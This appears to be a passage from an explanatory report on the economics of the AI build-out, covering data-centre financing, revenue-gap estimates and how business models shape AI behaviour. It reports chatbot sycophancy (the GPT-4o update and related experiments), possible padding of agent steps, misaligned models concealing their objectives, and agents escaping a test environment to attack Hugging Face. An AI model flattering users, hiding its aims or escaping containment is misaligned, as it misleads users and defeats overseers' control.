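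Anthropic's listing will probably make these profits more volatile. Its first trade implied a value of about $2 trillion, but by early December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. A shareholder with 10 per cent would have lost $60 billion on paper in about two weeks, which is more than AWS takes in during a quarter. The accounts will show only the change in value between the end of September and the end of December, but that could still be larger than the profit from renting out computers.

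### How a failure would spread

Suppose OpenAI could no longer raise money and paid Oracle half of what it owed. If OpenAI accounts for half of the revenue Oracle expects over the next three years, OpenAI's full bill would average about $55 billion a year. Oracle would lose around $28 billion a year, close to its EBITDA for the year to May 2026. It would spend somewhat less on electricity but still owe rent and interest. S&P warned that Oracle might be stuck with leases it couldn't exit, or have to find new tenants on worse terms.

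Oracle's rating would then probably fall to junk. In July, Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in the main index of American investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so they would have to sell Oracle's. Other companies borrowing to build data centres would probably have to pay higher interest too. The owners of the buildings would also suffer. The financing of a $14 billion data-centre project in Michigan depends explicitly on Oracle's rating. Investors were already trading an $18 billion loan for a campus in New Mexico at about 90 cents on the dollar in November, Dubitsky wrote.

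Nvidia would lose chip orders from Oracle just as its OpenAI shares fell in value. It might also have to pay some of the bills in Ohio, and it has promised its suppliers $390 billion. Microsoft and Amazon would lose expected revenue from OpenAI and have to write down their stakes. Smaller firms that borrow against their chips would also suffer if Oracle put a lot of unused capacity on the market.

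The risk of suppliers and customers financing each other would be much smaller if other customers wanted the capacity, and in September they did. Oracle told analysts that customers were using 97.9 per cent of its GPUs. It had also renewed or resold every GPU contract that ended in the quarter at prices 20 per cent higher than before, even though most of those chips were at least four years old. NVIDIA (2026) argued in August that demand no longer depended on a single developer, whereas a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout".

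Oracle might therefore soon find another tenant if OpenAI lost its customers to a rival. But the renewals came before GPU rents fell in November, and 300,000 chips in one place are harder to rent out than a few thousand. S&P expects that Oracle would do worse than the other large cloud companies if overall demand for AI fell, because it has less use for the chips itself and less money to last until demand recovers.

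### The telecom loans of 2000

Critics of these deals often compare them with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and internet network equipment, lent young telecom companies money to buy that equipment. Around the end of 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales, and Nortel had promised about $3 billion.

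One of Lucent's borrowers was WinStar, which was building wireless networks for offices. Lucent counted the equipment WinStar bought as sales. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, still owing Lucent about $700 million. Many other customers failed around the same time. So Lucent lost money on its loans and also lost the orders those loans had been financing, and its annual revenue fell by more than half in two years.

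Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts, writing that it didn't rely on financing its customers to increase its sales. Its investments in other companies were about 3 per cent of revenue for the first nine months of that financial year, and its customers paid their bills in 53 days on average. The companies it had invested in also got most of their money from others.

This was a good answer in 2025, but Nvidia has since agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and promised the credit support in Ohio. That support could reach $105 billion, about 29 per cent of Nvidia's revenue over the last four quarters. This is a larger share than all of Lucent's loans and guarantees were of Lucent's revenue. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) found that the industry was relying more on guarantees, leases and debt to pay for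 data centres.

Nvidia is much stronger than Lucent was, though. It made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, so it could cover the $105 billion with less than five months' profit. Most of the fibre that companies had laid by 2000 was also unused, while nearly all of Oracle's GPUs are busy. A wave of defaults would greatly reduce Nvidia's growth but would probably not bankrupt it. Oracle is more exposed because it has borrowed heavily to serve a customer that may not be able to pay.

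## The "$600 billion question": how much income would the build-out need?

Oracle's ability to repay its debts depends mostly on one customer, but the industry as a whole depends on final customers paying enough to cover all its data centres. In September 2023, David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, first estimated that customers would need to pay $200 billion to cover one year's purchases of AI chips. By July 2026 his estimate had reached $1.5 trillion. These figures are totals over the chips' whole working life, not yearly income.

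### Nvidia's sales, doubled twice

Cahn starts with Nvidia's data-centre sales at an annual rate. He doubles them because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result so that the company selling AI to the final customer keeps a gross margin of 50 per cent:

required revenue = Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales × 2 × 2

One estimate of the annual income the build-out would need is four times Nvidia's annualized sales. In 2023, sales of about $50 billion put that income at $200 billion. In June 2024, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* put it at $600 billion, based on sales of about $150 billion. The same calculation using Nvidia's latest quarter would give about $1.7 trillion.

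Cahn compared these sums with AI revenue. In 2023 he assumed AI revenue of about $75 billion a year for technology companies, including $10 billion each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, which left a "hole" of $125 billion. By 2024 the hole was $500 billion. His assumptions were generous, as he acknowledged, since OpenAI had the largest share of AI revenue and was earning only $3.4 billion a year.

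Cahn's calculation is flawed because he subtracted one year's revenue from what the chips must earn over their lifetime. His 2023 article did call the $200 billion "lifetime revenue", as quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn*. If the chips last six years, $600 billion is $100 billion a year, which is what he credited the industry with in 2024.

The subtraction would make sense if the industry kept buying chips at the same rate for six years. It would then have six years' worth of chips in use, and each year's worth would need to bring in $100 billion a year. So the $500 billion hole was a reasonable warning about where that rate of spending would lead, but a poor description of 2024.

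The formula also includes no separate return for investors, who wait years to get their money back, and it ignores chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. The assumption that chips are half the cost is better supported. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, priced a 200-megawatt data-centre campus at $8.2 billion. About 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips, at about $4 million each, would make up 57 per cent of that cost.

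### Yearly estimates from Bain and JPMorgan

The consulting firm Bain used a different method in *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025). It estimated that meeting demand for computing by 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Cloud providers can sustainably put about a quarter of their revenue into capital expenditure, so spending $500 billion would require revenue of $2 trillion a year.

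Bain then estimated where the money could come from. It assumed that businesses would move all their on-premises computing to the cloud, use AI to save about 20 per cent of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research, and spend all those savings on computing. Even these very favourable assumptions left a shortfall of $800 billion a year, though new products that people would pay extra for could help fill it.

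In November 2025, JPMorgan estimated that AI investment through 2030 would need $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10 per cent return. J.P. Morgan Asset Management equated this to $35 a month from every iPhone user, and cited estimates of more than $5 trillion for the whole build-out. The revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity", according to the report's wording in a post reproduced by 3dtested. That condition makes the figure look too low. At $650 billion a year, repaying $5 trillion with 10 per cent interest would take about 15 years, even with no running costs, and few people expect the chips to last that long.

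In July 2026, Cahn (2026) updated his own calculation in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He also reached $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that the largest data-centre owners were expected to spend in 2026.

| Estimate | Spending it covers | Revenue needed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2023 | One year | $200 billion | Life of the equipment |
| Cahn, 2024 | One year | $600 billion | Life of the equipment |
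| Cahn, 2025 | One year | $840 billion | Life of the equipment |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion a year | $2 trillion | Each year by 2030 |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | All AI investment through 2030 | $650 billion | Each year, without end |
| Cahn, 2026 | One year | $1.5 trillion | Life of the equipment |

Cahn's four estimates add up to about $3 trillion, which he described as the revenue needed to pay for everything built since ChatGPT's launch.

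### The sum for 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. The income they need from it each year, before running costs, is roughly:

yearly income = *K* ÷ *L* + *r* × *K* ÷ 2

*K* is the amount spent, *L* is how many years the equipment lasts, and *r* is the yearly return investors want. The first part recovers the amount spent. The second part covers the investors' return, and it is halved because the owner recovers the money gradually, so on average only half of it is tied up.

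With *K* at $730 billion, *L* at six years and *r* at 10 per cent, the income needed is $122 billion plus $36 billion, or about $158 billion a year. (Equal yearly payments on a six-year loan at 10 per cent would be $168 billion, because a borrower repays less of the principal in the early years.)

| Life of the equipment | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $262 billion | $280 billion | $298 billion |
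| 4 years | $201 billion | $219 billion | $237 billion |
| 6 years | $140 billion | $158 billion | $176 billion |
| 8 years | $110 billion | $128 billion | $146 billion |

The required income depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the rate of return. Halving the equipment's life from six years to three adds about $122 billion a year, while raising the return from 10 to 15 per cent adds $18 billion. Six years may be too short an average for all the spending, because buildings outlast chips. If all four firms divided their spending as Alphabet does, with 65 per cent on servers that last six years, and their buildings lasted 20 years, the required income would be close to the figure in the eight-year row.

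Some of the $730 billion isn't for AI. Amazon buys warehouse robots and satellites, and all the cloud providers still run ordinary websites and databases. If a fifth of the total is for such things, about $146 billion should be subtracted. But the total leaves out Oracle and CoreWeave, which together plan to spend about $130 billion over roughly the same period. It also omits some of the data centres that outside investors are building for the four firms. Meta, for instance, is paying only 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas. So $730 billion is a fair round figure for a year of AI spending.

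### How the years add up

Chips bought in 2024 and 2025 are still in use and still have to earn back their cost. The next table applies the same formula to each year's spending, with a six-year life and a 10 per cent return.

| Year of purchase | Capital expenditure | Income needed each year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | $54 billion | $54 billion |
| 2025 | $400 billion | $87 billion | $141 billion |
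| 2026 | $730 billion | $158 billion | $299 billion |
| 2027, forecast | $1,000 billion | $217 billion | $516 billion |

The figures for 2024, 2026 and 2027 come from Fitzgerald's numbers for the four firms. The 2025 figure is Van Nieuwerburgh's rounded total, which includes Oracle.

Data centres also need electricity, repairs and staff. CoreWeave's other operating costs were 88 cents for each dollar of depreciation in the June quarter. At that rate, running everything bought from 2024 to 2026 would cost about $200 billion a year, so the owners would need about $500 billion in all. Amazon and Google can probably run their data centres for less than CoreWeave, since they are much larger and have done it for longer.

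Final customers have to pay more than $500 billion, because the companies that build models and applications keep some of the money. In the first quarter of 2026, about 75 cents of every dollar customers spent on generative AI reached the owners of data centres. If that share stays the same, customers need to pay about $670 billion a year.

### What customers pay now

The 75 cents comes from Exponential View, a research firm founded by Azeem Azhar, which estimates AI revenue by counting each customer's payment once. DeLong reports its estimate in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that customers paid $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which application companies kept $2.5 billion, model developers $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion.

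DeLong compared that $30 billion with the $81.6 billion that Nvidia received in the same quarter, plus $15 billion for other chip designers. This comparison has the same problem as Cahn's hole, because it counts the full price of the chips in one quarter. Spread over six years, those chips cost about $4 billion a quarter.

AI revenue has grown a great deal since then. According to *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026), it came to $188 billion in the twelve months to October and was running at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the rate of a year earlier. That annual rate is about half of the $670 billion.

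The $345 billion may be too high. In June, Exponential View put the run rate at around $175 billion, and Azhar wrote that revenue was growing by about 43 per cent a quarter. That growth would have brought the run rate to about $280 billion by the end of October. The firm may have found revenue it had missed, or changed what it counts.

Other estimates are much lower, mainly because they cover less. Gartner expected customers to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, ICTbusiness reported. OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in $56 billion in the first nine months of the year, so Gartner must have either left out much of what they sell or underestimated their growth.

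Removing double counting also requires guesses. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach estimated 2025 revenue at $63 billion to $73 billion after subtracting $11 billion for overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI and an assumed $7 billion for Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google. The market research firm IDC (2026) considered it nearly impossible for outsiders to remove all the money that circulates between suppliers and customers.

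Counting only final customers avoids the worst of this problem. But a start-up that spends its investors' money on Claude still counts as a final customer, and it may stop paying when that money runs out.

The total probably leaves out income from advertising. Meta and Google use some of their chips to choose ads, and they earn back the cost of those chips from advertisers who never buy an AI product.

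### When the cash might come back

In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reported that this was the first time their capital spending had exceeded the money from their operations in records going back to 2011. The five also cut spending on share buybacks by 83 per cent, to $13.6 billion.

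Epoch AI had projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow at about this time, because capital expenditure was growing by 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by 23 per cent. If both trends lasted another year, the five firms would spend about $1.26 trillion and generate about $890 billion from operations. They would need to cover the gap of roughly $370 billion from savings, lenders and shareholders.

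In August, S&P Global Ratings forecast that those five firms and SpaceX would have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and would not recover until 2029. Microsoft may be an exception in 2026, since it still had cash left over in the latest quarter. S&P generally assumes in its models that 2028 will be the turning point, with revenue growing faster and capital expenditure growing more slowly. The recovery is therefore partly an assumption, and it will probably come later if either change doesn't happen.

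S&P had already moved its expected recovery date once. Earlier in 2026, it expected five firms to begin recovering in 2027 or 2028 and to reach $1 trillion a year in capital expenditure only in 2029, according to Fi-Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. By August it expected more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, partly because it had added SpaceX.

Other forecasts for 2027 are lower. Fitzgerald thinks four firms will probably spend $1 trillion. Benzinga's *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech’s $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI* (2026) reported that Moody's also expected spending to approach $1 trillion. In June, JPMorgan forecast more than $1.1 trillion in spending and more than $900 billion in operating cash flow, according to Fortune (2026).

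All these figures could soon be out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Bank of America expected the combined spending of the five largest spenders to reach $632 billion in 2029. Four of them will together pass that amount in 2026.

### Growth against a moving target

Optimists can point to how fast revenue is growing. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If total AI revenue grew by 43 per cent a quarter, it would go from $345 billion to $670 billion in less than six months.

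By then, customers would also have to start paying for the equipment bought in 2027. If the industry kept spending $1 trillion a year, it would have six years of purchases in use by the end of 2032, and on the same assumptions as before, customers would have to pay about $2.9 trillion a year. Revenue would need to grow by about 41 per cent a year to reach that. It now grows by roughly that much in a quarter, but the industry would have to sustain the annual rate for six years.

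You and Bye expected growth to slow eventually, as people come to use current models for most of the tasks that suit them. They thought growth in 2026 might be a one-off spurt due to coding agents, like the one that followed ChatGPT's launch. There are already signs of slowing. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $131 billion at the end of October, 25 per cent more than in August. That is still very fast growth, about 2.4-fold a year if it lasts.

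Full data centres are also on the optimists' side. In September almost all of Oracle's GPUs were in use, and the large cloud providers say they still can't meet demand. In 2024, Cahn wrote that the shortage of GPUs had mostly ended and warned that the chips of that time would lose value quickly. Rents for those chips were rising again two years later. He now sees a clearer way to earn the money back, thanks to AI coding, but thinks it will take "another Claude code or o1 moment" to justify the spending. (OpenAI's o1 was its first model trained to reason at length before answering.)

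Goldman Sachs made an optimistic argument in October 2025 that now looks weaker. It estimated that productivity gains from AI would bring the owners of capital in the United States revenue worth $8 trillion in today's money, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman was not concerned about the amount of investment, because it was below 1 per cent of American output, compared with 2 to 5 per cent in earlier booms.

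Van Nieuwerburgh now estimates that the American build-out will require $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of output a year. That would be a larger share than canals, railways or telecoms took in their booms. If the spending is spread evenly and discounted at 10 per cent a year, its present value is about $7.6 trillion, nearly as much as Goldman's central estimate. The investment could still pay off, but no longer by a comfortable margin.

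Cahn's most important objection is that companies renting out GPUs have little control over prices. A company that owns the only railway between two cities can charge a lot, but many companies rent out the same GPUs. If they buy too many, competition could push rents down to the cost of running the chips, leaving nothing to cover the purchase price. Investors could then lose a great deal of money even if AI is very useful to customers.

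Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warned that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. That seems too strong for Microsoft, which can still pay for its data centres from its operations, but fits Oracle better. Debt increases the danger. JPMorgan found that lenders were covering on average more than 85 per cent of project costs, which it took as a sign of favourable credit. But if a project with an 85 per cent loan loses 15 per cent of its value, its owners lose their whole investment. Van Nieuwerburgh noted that separate companies often do this borrowing, so the firm that uses the data centre can appear to have little debt.

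Customers will keep spending more on AI only if it helps them produce more or cut costs. By mid-2026, economists at the Federal Reserve had found little sign of this in national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on productivity was small so far, and attributed most of the recent improvement to factors that predate generative AI. They also found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Those firms could become large customers, or they could have decided that they don't need AI.

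### What the building boom adds to the American economy

The build-out has had a smaller effect on the American economy than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) put spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). But he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026.

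Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter, investment was above that trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but he assumed that 75 per cent of the extra was imported. A chip from Taiwan is counted as American investment and then subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American GDP. Excluding imports leaves extra investment of about 0.3 per cent of GDP.

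The rise in share prices that came with the boom had about as much effect, because people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman left out any productivity gains, which he called "debatable and not large".

The model works much the same in reverse. If the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after that. Furman wrote that this would look nothing like a recession, but cautioned that the estimate came from only one model. Widespread defaults by companies that have borrowed to build data centres could do more damage than the fall in spending alone.

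## What each way of earning pushes firms to do

A firm with large bills tends to build what its customers pay for. Each of the four ways of earning rewards something slightly different, and none rewards exactly what the user wants. Researchers have measured some of these conflicts, while others are only inferred from prices and costs.

| Way of earning | What raises profit | What the user wants | Where the two part | Evidence |
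|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | More rented hours, higher rents, longer contracts | Cheap computing they can give up | The customer needs less but still owes rent | Visible in contracts |
| Monthly fees | Subscribers who stay but use little | Good, honest answers at any time | Flattery may keep subscribers; weaker models save money | People's preference for flattery measured, its effect on renewals only argued |
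| Usage fees | More tokens | A finished task at the lowest cost | Long answers and needless steps | Argued |
| Advertising | More views and clicks | Impartial answers and privacy | Answers that favour advertisers or prolong the chat | Measured in experiments, but not for ChatGPT's labelled ads |

### Flattery that tests well

Monthly fees and advertising both reward a company for keeping its users. If 5 per cent of subscribers to a $20-a-month plan cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If cancellations fall to 4.5 per cent, the average payment rises to $444. A company can reduce cancellations by making its chatbot more useful, or by making it tell people what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

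In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

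OpenAI also had a chance to stop the update before launch. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the usual tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

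None of this shows that OpenAI was trying to raise revenue. Thumbs-up ratings don't directly bring in money, and the public backlash suggests that obvious flattery is bad for business. But a company that keeps choosing the version its users like best can end up with a model that flatters them, even if nobody intended it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people prefer sycophantic models. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

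Two experiments followed, with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either agreed or disagreed with them. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Agreeing AI compared with disagreeing AI | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
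| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

So people preferred the AI that made them less willing to repair a relationship, but the size of that preference is less certain. In the second experiment, the researchers told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13 per cent is therefore the difference between a flattering chatbot and a harsh one, and a balanced chatbot might do better than the harsh one. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, not whether they came back or paid. The models are now old, as the researchers tested them between March and August 2025.

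Cheng and colleagues argued that developers have little reason to curb flattery because it keeps people engaged. Their results support the claim that people prefer AI that flatters them. It is plausible that this preference increases revenue, but the effect has not been measured.

### The subscriber who stays away

A flat fee also pushes in the other direction, because the company pays for every answer but earns no more when a subscriber asks more questions. Its most profitable subscribers renew every month and rarely open the app, so it has a reason to keep people subscribed but not to prolong their chats.

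This argument is based on costs, not on measurements of how chatbots behave. It also suggests a different conflict between seller and user, because the seller can save money by giving a hard question to a cheap model, and a user who gets a confident but shallow answer may never know.

Advertising has no such limit in principle, because a longer conversation has room for more ads. But OpenAI gains little from longer conversations today, because ChatGPT's ads may bring in no more per message than a short answer costs. Meta, by contrast, can show someone another post at almost no cost. If answers become cheaper to produce or ads more valuable, OpenAI's incentives will become more like Meta's.

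Advertising also gives a company a reason to slant its chatbot's answers. In a small experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants preferred replies with hidden ads until they learned the ads were there. Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude removes this incentive, but the company still has a reason to let Claude flatter subscribers.

### Paying for needless steps

With usage fees, the seller earns more when a model writes a longer answer or an agent takes extra steps. In the 50-step coding task described earlier, ten needless steps would raise the number of input tokens by 37 per cent, and the customer would pay for the extra tokens.

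Competition limits this if customers compare the cost of finished tasks instead of the price of tokens. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that needs 100,000 of them costs $1 per task. One priced at $6 that needs 200,000 costs $1.20, so the model with the higher price per token costs less per task.

A shortage of chips also reduces the temptation to sell wasted tokens. When every chip is busy, a wasted token replaces one that another customer would have bought, so the developer gains nothing from it. The temptation is much greater when a developer has promised to pay for more computing than it can sell. It owes that money whether or not it uses the computing, so almost all the revenue from extra tokens is profit.

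Companies have begun to pay attention to how much they spend on AI. In June 2026, Sam Altman called their concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The same article cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, in which 40 per cent reported cost savings of less than 10 per cent. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were becoming aware of how much they spent on Claude.

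These checks probably work best in coding, where a company can count the tokens, run the tests and try a rival's model on the same task. They work less well when the buyer can't tell whether an hour of reasoning was necessary. The surveys measure disappointment with the results, so whether firms pad deliberately remains a suspicion.

### Bills that arrive whether or not a model is ready

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments to suppliers, Kahn reported. Those commitments average about $5.8 billion a month in the year to September 2027 and nearly $10 billion a month from then until the end of 2030. Anthropic owes most of this money on a schedule, even if it spends extra months on testing.

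Even a company without such contracts loses sales by delaying a new model. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $5.5 billion a month. If, for illustration, a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, each month of delay would lose the company more than $550 million in sales. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and didn't return.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that this pressure is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom", and called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. But Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with the rest of the plan depending on the whole industry. Anthropic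 had similarly said in June that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

A company that slowed down alone would still have to pay its bills, and it would lose customers to its rivals. It is therefore reasonable for a company to slow down only if the others do, but this condition is also convenient, because the company can call for restraint without giving up any revenue until everyone else agrees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Rules that bind every developer would answer both concerns, since no firm could gain by ignoring them.

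The same pressure encourages developers to hand their research to AI. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

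Anthropic has described this practice as a commercial necessity, but it has also warned investors that it poses serious risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) could undermine the research they carry out, including safety research. Anthropic added that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment.

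### Six months of testing, then days

The most direct evidence that competition has shortened safety testing concerns OpenAI. The company tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but in April 2025 it gave testers only days to examine its new reasoning model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The original Financial Times report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described the tests as less thorough and short of resources. Sources also said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta and Google.

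Automating some of the work can shorten testing without making it worse, but the testers' complaints about thoroughness are harder to explain by automation. Companies also have a clear commercial motive to shorten testing. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after the report and an updated version, GPT-5.1, about three months after that, so six months of testing would have taken about twice as long as the gap between the two releases.

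This testimony covers only one company in one period, and OpenAI has since shown that it will sometimes stop. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of its agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some training in response. Within weeks of the attack, however, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The pause shows that a serious incident can outweigh commercial pressure for a while, but not how much testing OpenAI would have done without that pressure.

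### Customers who pay for caution

Amodei also argues that commercial success can make AI safer. A company that builds carefully and still wins customers would force its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Profits would pay for safety research, which needs access to the most capable models and a lot of computing power.

A business that lets an agent edit its software loses money if the agent deletes a database or hides a mistake, so it has good reason to pay more for a reliable model. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. These customers are also less likely than a lonely subscriber to reward flattery, because a coding agent that praises broken code is useless to them.

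Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers, such as the victims of a criminal who uses the same model to write malware. Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. If so, neither the developer nor its customers would bear the full cost, and the price of a token wouldn't reflect it.

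Some customers even want fewer safeguards. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court, but in September an appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a national security risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases. The refusal hurt its business, but the company accepted that knowingly, which is better evidence of its principles than an essay would be.

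Anthropic's legal structure gives it some room to do this. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of its directors. But the duty to balance interests doesn't set how much money the company must give up. Mowshowitz also judged the trust to be a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

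Outsiders could test the claim that profits fund safety research if they knew how developers used their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this information, along with how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

### Does more computing buy a lead?

Developers justify their large commitments partly by arguing that the company with the most computing power will have the best models. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing, had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records.

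If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a rough guess), 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million GPU-hours. At $10 an hour, that costs $280 million, or 3 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

Some of the progress comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and learns from the results. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining performance but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. These examples show that pretraining performance is an incomplete measure of training. They don't show that computing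 power is unimportant, since reinforcement learning needs it too.

Better methods also make a lead expensive to hold, because the leader has to keep paying for new advances while followers can wait for old ones to get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model of the same capability. At that rate, a rival could match a $280 million training run a year later for about $47 million. The drop may be even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at 16 to 60 times for the most efficient models, which would cut the cost to between $5 million and $18 million.

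Much of what followers need may be data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with publicly available methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than frontier runs use, so the balance could be different at the frontier.

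The best argument for buying more computing is that it helps a company find and use better methods. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods also work better at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A rich company would gain much more from that method than a poor one, even if both knew about it.

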